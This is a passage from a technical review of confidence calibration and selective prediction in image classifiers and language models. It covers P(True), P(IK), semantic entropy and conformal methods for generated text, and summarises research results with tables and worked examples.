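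Within most families, larger models had somewhat higher ECE after temperature scaling and lower classification error. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data explained the differences between families. For one 50-layer model, ECE stayed between 1.8% and 1.9% whether pretraining used 1.3 million, 13 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was a major cause, but they did not isolate which aspect of it mattered.

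The effect of size also depended on the test images. When Minderer and colleagues blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted the images, calibration got worse at every size, but in most families it worsened less in the larger models. In those families, the larger models were worse calibrated than the smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

Even the sign of the relationship between accuracy and ECE could depend on how many bins the researcher used. With few answers in a bin, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by chance, and ECE counts that difference as miscalibration. Minderer and colleagues' main ImageNet test had about 400 images per bin, which gives the measured accuracy a standard error of 2.5 percentage points if the true accuracy is 50%, but 1.1 points if it is 95%. Using many bins therefore favours accurate models. These chance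 errors are about as large as many of the ECE differences being studied.

Minderer and colleagues also compared the total penalty two models would incur if each abstention carried a fixed penalty. The larger model had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than the smaller model's, but an ECE 0.9 points higher. Its total penalty was lower at every abstention rate up to 70%. This is good evidence that accuracy can matter more than calibration to someone using a selective classifier, but it doesn't show which model ranked its answers better.

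### What predicted good ranking

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured ranking directly for 523 ImageNet classifiers that anyone could download. They used each model's highest output probability as its confidence score. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, and its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.03, which is practically zero. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.)

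The correlations within families were often strong but differed in sign. The table lists them for some of the larger families. A positive number in the last column means calibration improved with size.

| Family | Models | AUROC and accuracy | AUROC and size | Calibration and size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
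| ViT, best training methods | 31 | 0.84 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 | −0.79 | 0.94 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.63 | −0.47 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Larger ViTs were better at ranking their answers by confidence but were worse calibrated. Larger models of XCiT, another transformer design, were better calibrated but worse at ranking. In EfficientNet-V2, both ranking and calibration got worse with size. A clear scaling trend found in one of these families would therefore not have held in the others.

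Distillation was the training method that helped most. It trains a network to reproduce the output probabilities of another network, its teacher, rather than only the correct labels. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of otherwise similar models and found that distillation almost always raised AUROC, even when the teacher's AUROC was much lower than the student's. They had no explanation for why it worked so well. Pretraining on a larger dataset tended to lower AUROC slightly.

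Architecture also mattered, but not by itself. At any given size, one group of ViTs was better at ranking and calibration than every other family, while ViTs trained by other methods were not. Two ViTs from the successful group, with only 22 and 36 million parameters, had a higher AUROC than a large ViT pretrained on 4 billion images specifically to improve its uncertainty estimates. Galil and colleagues compared the training settings and found no convincing explanation for the difference. The successful methods all used more images per training step, but only about twice as many as some of the unsuccessful ones.

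EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than a small ViT and had a better AURC, but it could not reach 95% accuracy by abstaining, at any coverage. The small ViT was over 95% accurate at any coverage below 50%. The best ViT for this purpose reached 99% accuracy while answering on 47% of the images.

The near-zero correlation between AUROC and accuracy should be interpreted cautiously, because AUROC can rise when a model gets worse. In the ten-question example, the large model's three least confident answers are all right. If they were wrong instead, its accuracy would fall from 80% to 50%, but its AUROC would rise from 0.44 to 0.88, because the lowest confidence scores would now belong to wrong answers. Its selective risk would be no lower at any coverage. Galil and colleagues consider this kind of case artificial, and point out that the model with the highest AUROC of the 523 also had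 the fourth-highest accuracy, which shows that a high AUROC doesn't just reflect low accuracy. Still, a more accurate model often no longer makes the mistakes that were easiest to spot, so it can be more useful as a selective classifier even if its AUROC is no higher.

### The gap to a perfect selective classifier

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) investigate why real classifiers fall short of perfect ranking. They use the same benchmark as the E-AURC, a ranking with all the errors last. For a classifier with overall accuracy $a$, the benchmark's accuracy at coverage $c$ is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$. The selective classification gap is the benchmark's accuracy minus the real classifier's accuracy at the same coverage, so its average over all coverages is the E-AURC.

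They prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

| Term | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label noise | Some inputs have no certain label | Cleaner or repeated labels |
| Approximation error | The model is too limited to match the best possible classifier | A larger or better model |
| Ranking error | The score selects the wrong inputs to answer | A score that puts the answers in a better order |
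| Sampling error | The test set is finite | More labelled examples |
| Optimization and shift | Training was imperfect, or new inputs differ from old ones | Better training or adaptation to the new inputs |

Suppose some photographs are ambiguous, so that a classifier has a 95% chance of being right on half its inputs and 65% on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the benchmark, which accepts correct predictions first, has no errors at 50% coverage. A score based on the photographs could reach at most 95% accuracy at that coverage, by selecting the clearer half. If the actual score selects a mixture and gets 85% right, it falls 15 points short of the benchmark, 5 because of label noise and 10 because of ranking error.

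The sum is only an upper bound, so we can't use it to work out how much of a real gap each term causes. A model can be very inaccurate and still have no gap, because the benchmark has the same accuracy. If every image had one certain label, the gap would consist entirely of ranking error, apart from sampling error, however limited the model was.

Rabanser and Papernot report that larger models had smaller gaps, both among image classifiers and in a small experiment with language models. The language-model experiment tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on two multiple-choice tests, using the probability of the first answer token as the confidence score. The last column below converts their E-AURC figures to the relative version by dividing by $-a\ln a$, the difference in AURC between random and perfect ranking at accuracy $a$.

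| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | E-AURC | Relative E-AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

On this measure, the larger model's ranking was no better on one test and slightly worse on the other. Higher accuracy can explain the whole reduction in the gap. This is only one pair of models, but most of the reduction in E-AURC across Yan and Guo's three models also came with higher accuracy.

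### Repairing the ranking

With more than two labels, temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence. In a three-label example from Rabanser and Papernot, one image has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their confidences are 0.58 and 0.51 at $T = 1$, but 0.41 and 0.43 at $T = 3$. The order reverses because a higher temperature gives more weight to the less likely labels, and the first image has two moderately likely alternatives while the second has only one likely alternative.

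Researchers disagree about how much temperature scaling helps. Galil and colleagues found that it usually improved AUROC on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, while Rabanser and Papernot found that it left the gap on CIFAR-100 largely unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot argue that scaling should very rarely swap the ranking of two answers, because their confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures. That argument seems too strong, since a pair that has crossed stays swapped until the curves cross again. But the improvement Galil and colleagues found was mostly in models that needed a temperature below 1. Overconfident networks, which need a temperature above 1, tended to rank their answers worse after scaling.

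Averaging several networks was more reliable. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot got the largest reductions in the gap from ensembles of five separately trained networks. Averaging can reorder the answers because the networks may agree on one image and disagree on another, even when a single network gives both the same confidence.

They also trained a small additional network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models, this network predicted the errors of ordinary classifiers better than the classifiers' confidence did, with or without temperature scaling. It had little advantage over the ensembles. The ordinary classifiers' features therefore contained information about likely mistakes that their confidence did not reflect.

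By 2025, researchers could reasonably think that repairing calibration took little compute, at least when new inputs resembled the held-out ones. Improving ranking usually took more, because distillation requires training a new model and an ensemble of five requires training and running five. Some researchers were studying methods that needed less compute. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023), for example, evaluates corrections to the scores of trained classifiers. Researchers could not infer calibration or ranking from a model's accuracy, so they had to measure both for each new model.

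## Early language-model results: self-knowledge seems to grow with size, 2022 to 2023

A language model is also a classifier, since it gives a probability to every possible next token. Early evidence on language models' confidence was more encouraging than the evidence on image classifiers. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) found that BERT and RoBERTa, then widely used, were calibrated without any correction when the test examples resembled their training examples. On less familiar examples, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of the baseline models.

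Expectations for larger models came mostly from an Anthropic paper. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. All four were trained with the same setup on 850 billion tokens of text, which makes this a cleaner comparison of sizes than most.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022) began with multiple-choice questions, labelling the options with letters so that each answer was a single token. On BIG Bench, a set of more than 150 varied tasks, calibration nearly always improved with model size, and it improved further when the prompt included a few worked examples. The larger models were well calibrated even on tasks that were hard for them. Calibration was worse when a model had to write out the option's text instead of its letter. Accuracy and calibration both rose with size,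 but there was no obvious causal link between them, since the tasks with the highest accuracy were not the ones with the best calibration.

### P(True): judging a proposed answer

Open questions have no options to choose from, so Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, then put the question and answer into a new prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, filling in a missing word in a passage, and writing short Python functions.

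When the prompt contained the same six solved examples for every task, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(True) noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted almost every answer. Using twenty examples from the task itself made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but improved its AUROC less.

Showing the model five of its own answers before asking whether one of them was correct also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. If the five answers to "Who was the third president of the United States?" are Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington, the spread is a reason to doubt Monroe.

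Kadavath and colleagues then kept only the answers with P(True) above 0.5. These were much more accurate than the full set, and the difference grew with model size. They took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

The growing difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same filter can produce a larger gain when the model starts out more accurate. For example, a filter that keeps 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would raise accuracy from 5% to 17%, a gain of 12 points, but from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 points.

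Better evidence comes from an experiment in which models of each size judged answers written by models of every size. Larger models had a higher AUROC as judges, but their answers were also harder to judge. The first effect was stronger, so larger models were still better at ranking their own answers. Higher accuracy alone would not explain this improvement in discrimination.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried to predict success from how varied a model's sampled answers were. But on programming problems this score got worse as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

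### P(IK): predicting whether the model can answer

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a model's estimate from the question alone, before it proposes an answer. Models have to be trained to make this estimate. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted how many were right. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an extra output to the network and trained the whole model to predict these labels.

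On new trivia questions, P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was very well calibrated in the larger models, and the smallest models had the highest calibration error. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information, although the training questions had included none. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

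Transfer to other kinds of task was weaker. The table compares the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python functions. Neither version was trained on the school maths problems. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

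| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

P(IK) failed in different ways on arithmetic and missing words. After training on trivia alone, it ranked arithmetic questions very well but gave them the wrong values, which a few labelled arithmetic questions could correct. On missing words it gave low values to everything and also ranked badly, so moving the threshold would not have helped much. Transfer improved with model size, with larger models generally reaching higher AUROC on the unfamiliar tasks.

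P(IK) could simply estimate how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether the particular model knows the answer. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. So P(IK) includes some information specific to the model, but a difference of about six points is small, and P(IK) may well mostly reflect general difficulty.

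### Why next-word training produces calibration

Nobody had trained these models to be calibrated. The likely reason that they were is the loss used in pretraining, which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a certain token follows in a fraction $q$ of similar contexts and the model gives it probability $p$. The average loss, counting everything else as one alternative, is

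$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)},$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. If $q$ is 0.6, a model that gives 0.7 has an average loss of 0.696 and could reduce it to 0.673 by giving 0.6. A loss with this property, that the true probability always gives the lowest average, is called a proper loss.

No real model finds the true probabilities for all text, but a weaker condition is enough for a model to be close to calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proved that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no simple, smooth correction to its outputs would reduce the loss much. A model can therefore lack knowledge of most facts and still be calibrated, as long as its mistakes have no simple pattern that training could have removed.

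Kalai and colleagues give a short version of the argument for whole responses. Take the set $A$ of all responses to which the model gives more than some fixed probability, multiply their probabilities by $s$, and rescale so that everything still adds up to 1. At $s = 1$, the derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \hat{p}(A) - p(A),$$

where $\hat{p}(A)$ is the total probability the model gives to those responses and $p(A)$ is their true share. If the two differ, a slight change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training has not finished. This is weaker than full calibration, since it concerns a single cut-off.

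The image classifiers of 2017 were trained on the same loss as language models but were badly overconfident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while those training image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue as the held-out loss gets worse, as in the CIFAR-100 run described earlier.

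This kind of calibration is limited in what it can mean because the loss rewards predicting what people write, which is usually but not always true. Kadavath and colleagues say that their analysis does not distinguish between what people write and what is true, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect the argument to fail on questions based on popular misconceptions.

### From tokens to whole answers

Calibration on the next token is enough for a lettered multiple-choice question, but not for an open question, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define confidence by meaning. They sample 50 responses to a question, group those that give the same answer, and use the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this share matches how often the largest group's answer is right.

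The loss argument extends to this case only if something in the network indicates how likely each answer is before the model starts writing. Suppose a model's largest group has 70% of the probability but is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by giving less probability to every wording of that answer. But it writes one token at a time, so it would need that early indication to start adjusting at the first token, before it has settled on a wording. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left. It is still a conjecture, supported by proofs of weaker claims, that training finds these improvements when they are easy to learn, and that they are easy to learn when the network has this early indication.

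The researchers tested the conjecture's predictions in more than 650 experiments, using models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, factual questions and maths. Pretrained models that answered directly were almost always well calibrated, whether they answered in a word or a full sentence. Calibration got much worse when the same models wrote out their reasoning on maths problems. This was expected, because a model usually can't predict its answer before working through the problem. Oddly, these models were underconfident. On easy problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it came from well under 100% of the samples.

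They also tested the condition directly by adding a small component to pretrained models and training it to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. Models whose component predicted this distribution well were also better calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that size made no significant difference to semantic calibration. Pretrained models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the large ones, which conflicts with the trend that Kadavath and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions. The format of those questions is a plausible explanation, because the layout of the options greatly affected calibration. If so, part of the early trend came from larger models getting better at handling lettered options. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test the separate finding that ranking with P(True) improved.

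### What post-training changed

Early results were worse for post-trained models, which are what most people use. OpenAI's 2023 calibration charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated, but that its confidence no longer matched its accuracy after reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that the charts come from a multiple-choice test, so they are not direct evidence about generated text.

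Reinforcement learning need not preserve calibration. Suppose one of two answers is right 60% of the time and the model earns 1 point for a right answer. Giving the likelier answer 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while always giving it earns 0.60. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives that answer with probability 1, whereas the average log loss is lowest at a probability of 0.6.

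Training on human preferences may mostly distort the values of a model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked badly miscalibrated, but that temperature scaling with $T = 2.5$ largely fixed this on three tests. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) drew the conclusion in its title from multiple-choice questions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pretrained model to correct GPT-4o's confidence without labelled answers, cutting its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

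Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes the harm to fine-tuning on example responses. It found that longer fine-tuning did more harm and that reinforcement learning afterwards added little. Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the reverse in three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. Calibration stayed fairly good after fine-tuning on examples and became much worse after preference optimisation. Both results could be right for their own training recipes, because a model fine-tuned on a small dataset can overfit, much as the image classifiers did, even though this fine-tuning uses the log loss.

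Post-training can damage calibration, but it doesn't always. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), the post-trained versions of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model family, had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the pretrained versions at every size tested.

Comparisons between released models are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while similarly confident answers from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right only 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the difference could also come from changes in training between the two models.

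### Confidence in words

A model can also state its confidence in its reply. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to do this on arithmetic. For each type of problem, they measured how often GPT-3 was right, then trained it to state that percentage after its answers. The training problems were mostly addition and subtraction. One test set had multiplication and division, and another had questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 100.

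The table gives the average squared error of the confidence on each test set, in percent. The constant guess is the single probability that scored best on the training problems.

| Confidence score | Many right answers | Multiplication and division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated percentage, after training | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Constant guess | 34.1 | 15.3 |

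Stated confidence was much better on questions with many correct answers, where the probability of any one answer is low even if it is right. On multiplication and division, it was no better than the constant guess. Lin and colleagues could not measure a trend with model size, because smaller models got so many problems wrong that always stating 0% confidence would have been reasonably calibrated.

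*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that post-trained models could state useful confidence without special training. It compared two ways of measuring confidence. The first sampled ten answers and used the share that agreed with the most common one to estimate the model's own probability for that answer. The second asked the model for its best guesses and the probability that each was right. The table shows the results on 1,000 science exam questions when the second method asked for four guesses. AUC is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, so higher is better.

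| Model | ECE, sampled | ECE, stated | AUC, sampled | AUC, stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated for all five models, often by a lot, but for selective prediction it worked about as well for the two OpenAI models and worse for the other three. Some of the fall in AUC may come from lower accuracy, since the two methods can produce different answers. The pattern differed on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.462 to 0.619. The calibration results alone would overstate how much asking for a percentage helps a system decide which questions to skip.

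Temperature scaling did not close the calibration gap, and GPT-4's sampled confidence still had an ECE of 0.165 afterward. One likely reason is that ten identical samples give a confidence of exactly 100%, which no temperature can lower.

### The choice to answer

None of these experiments tested whether a model would abstain unprompted. Kadavath and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold for P(True) and did the filtering themselves. Tian and colleagues asked for a guess in every prompt, and Lin and colleagues kept GPT-3's answers fixed while they trained it to state its confidence.

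In the closest thing to such a test, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. This is still a definite answer, but choosing it means rejecting every specific answer. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and including twenty worked examples in the prompt did not fix this.

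## Reject options and conformal prediction for generated text, 2020 to 2026

The classical reject option works with a short list of labels, each with its own probability. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about $10^{94}$ different answers of 20 tokens, so no method can score them all. Many of those answers also mean the same thing. A long answer can contain both correct and incorrect sentences, so withholding all of it to avoid misleading the user also discards what the model got right. From 2020 on, researchers adapted selective prediction to these conditions by developing better confidence scores for text and by adding statistical guarantees to whatever scores they had.

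### Unfamiliar questions and inputs

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied a task halfway between classification and free text. Their BERT model answered each question by selecting a span from a given passage, so the possible answers still formed a finite list. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another source, such as news or trivia. The probability the model gave its top answer was a good confidence score on SQuAD but was too high on the unfamiliar questions. With a single threshold, the model therefore answered too many unfamiliar questions relative to familiar ones.

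To fix this, they trained a separate small classifier, which they called a calibrator, to predict whether the model's answer was right. Its only inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. The training questions came from SQuAD and from a third source that did not appear in the test. The table gives averages over 20 combinations of sources.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
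| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Highest probability, model also trained on the third source | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third source | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The extra questions were more useful for training the calibrator than for training the model itself. This supports training the rejector separately, at least when the test questions differ from the training questions. But the calibrator closed less than a third of the gap to a perfect ranking at 80% accuracy, and less than a fifth at 90%. Averaging the model's probabilities over 30 runs, with different parts of the network switched off at random, did slightly better than the calibrator (57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy) and needed no extra data, but it took 30 times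 as much computation.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, looked at models that write their own text. When they gave CNN articles to a summarization model trained on BBC articles, it sometimes produced "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. An obvious confidence score for generated text is perplexity,

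$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Bigr),$$

which is low when the model gave high probabilities to the $T$ tokens it wrote. Perplexity turned out to be a poor guide to whether an article was unfamiliar. Used to tell CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, it had an AUROC of 0.424, slightly worse than chance, because the summaries of the unfamiliar articles tended to have lower perplexity.

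Ren and colleagues instead used the network's internal activations, averaged over the text. They fitted one bell-shaped distribution to these averages for the training data and another for a broad sample of web text. Their score is the distance of a new text from the first distribution minus its distance from the second. The score had an AUROC of 0.958 on the same articles when computed on the summaries. It failed on one set of legal texts in a translation experiment, with an AUROC of 0.355. Those texts shared more of their words with the training data than any other test set did, which may be why no score separated them from the training data.

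These AUROCs measure how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Kamath and colleagues argue that rejecting everything unfamiliar is too cautious, since models still get many unfamiliar questions right. Ren and colleagues therefore combined the distance score with perplexity to decide which outputs to show. They report that the combination worked much better than perplexity alone on unfamiliar inputs, while perplexity was a reasonable choice on familiar ones.

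### Grouping answers by meaning

Perplexity mixes uncertainty about what to answer with uncertainty about how to word it. Semantic entropy, a score Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, is meant to remove the effect of wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

Like Nakkiran and colleagues' confidence measure, it groups sampled answers by meaning. A language model checks pairs of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If $p(c)$ is the share of the probability that belongs to group $c$, the semantic entropy is

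$$-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c).$$

It is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread over more groups.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" ten times with ten different wordings of "Paris", and "What is the capital of Australia?" five times with "Canberra" and five times with "Sydney". If we treat each wording as a separate answer and each sample as equally likely, the entropy is 2.30 for France and 0.69 for Australia, so the model looks more certain about Australia. If we instead group answers by meaning, the entropy is 0 for France and still 0.69 for Australia, so the model correctly looks more certain about France.

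Semantic entropy cannot detect an error the model makes every time. If all ten samples had been "Sydney", the score would have been 0. It is also harder to apply to long answers, because two biographies that differ only in one date do not imply each other.

### Split conformal prediction

A confidence score does not come with a threshold. Conformal prediction, which is older than language models, provides one along with a guarantee, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's method does for plain rejection. Its usual output is a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for an error target $\alpha$:

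1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is higher when label $y$ fits input $x$ worse, such as 1 minus the model's probability for $y$.
2. Compute the score of the right label for each of $n$ calibration examples that played no part in training.
3. Sort these scores and take the $k$th smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$, where
$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

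With 99 calibration examples and a 10% error target, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, each set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A smudged digit with probabilities of 0.75 for a 7, 0.20 for a 1 and 0.05 for a 2 gets the set {7, 1}. A clearly printed 7 gets a set with one label, and a system can abstain when a set has more than one.

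The proof is short. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are sorted. It is therefore among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, apart from ties, and in that case the right label is in the set. The argument assumes nothing about the model or the score. It does need enough examples: with eight, $k$ would be 9, so there is no threshold to choose and the set has to include every label. (The conformal literature calls the probability that a set contains the right label its coverage, which is a different quantity from the share of questions a system answers.)

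Conformal prediction works unchanged for language models on multiple-choice tests because the list of options is finite. *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary experiments on medical exam questions with two scoring rules. Larger prediction sets were associated with lower accuracy under both rules. Under one rule, they were also associated with more frequent abstention when the question offered that option. Under the other, the association with abstention was positive when the models answered directly but weakened or disappeared when they reasoned step by step. Removing essential information from the questions made the sets grow, often until they included most of the options.

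### Sampling until a set of answers is good enough

With free text, nobody can carry out the last step, because there are too many possible answers to compare with the threshold. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, replaced it with a rule for when to stop sampling. Their procedure has three thresholds, $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$:

1. Sample a response from the model.
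2. Discard it if its overlap with a response already in the set is above $\lambda_1$, or if the model's probability for it, adjusted for length, is below $\lambda_2$.
3. Otherwise add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the whole set, such as the highest or the total of the responses' probabilities.
4. Stop if this score is at least $\lambda_3$ or after 20 samples. Otherwise sample again.

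To choose the thresholds, Quach and colleagues try many combinations on calibration questions and count how often the final set contains no acceptable response. If this happens $e$ times in $n$ questions and the highest tolerable failure rate is $\epsilon$, they compute the probability of $e$ or fewer failures at a true rate of $\epsilon$ and keep the combination only if that probability is small. With 100 questions, a tolerance of 20% and a significance level of 5%, a combination tested alone may fail at most 13 times. Testing many combinations requires a correction, just as trying many thresholds does in Geifman and El-Yaniv's method. They use the passing combination with the smallest sets and the fewest unnecessary samples. If no combination passes, the system abstains from the whole task.

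The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration questions, the set for a new question contains an acceptable response with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

A simplified case shows how the cost depends on accuracy. If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the set contains a right answer with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ after

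$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \epsilon}{\ln(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

samples. With a tolerance of 10%, that takes 3 samples if $p$ is 0.6 and 7 if $p$ is 0.3. If $p$ is 0.02 it takes 114, far beyond the limit of 20, so no choice of thresholds could meet the target on such questions alone.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, sets scored with the model's probabilities were less than half as large, averaged over the targets, as sets scored by counting samples. On the longer texts, the two approaches gave sets of similar size. Counting took more unnecessary samples than scoring a set by its most probable response, which largely avoided them.

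These results depend heavily on what counts as acceptable. A news summary was acceptable if its overlap with a human summary reached a fixed level. An X-ray report was acceptable if another model extracted the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report. The guarantee applies to these automatic judgments. If the automatic check wrongly accepts the set for 5% of questions, a 10% limit on the failures it detects allows up to 15% real failures.

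The user must also choose among the several responses in a set, at least one of which is acceptable. Quach and colleagues partly address this with a second procedure that selects individual sentences and bounds the probability that any of them is wrong.

### Deleting claims until the rest is reliable

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return one text instead of a set. They observe that a vaguer statement is true in more circumstances than a specific one. "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true wherever in the state he was born, so it covers a set of more specific answers without listing them. A system can therefore make a text more reliable by removing details.

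Their method uses GPT-4 to split each response into separate claims. It then samples five other responses to the same prompt and scores each claim by how many of those five contain it. A person marks every claim in the calibration responses as true or false. Let $r_i$ be the highest score of any false claim in response $i$, or minus infinity if it has none. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the $k$th smallest $r_i$, with the same $k$ as before. For a new response, the system keeps only the claims that score above $\hat{q}$, and GPT-4 merges them into a text.

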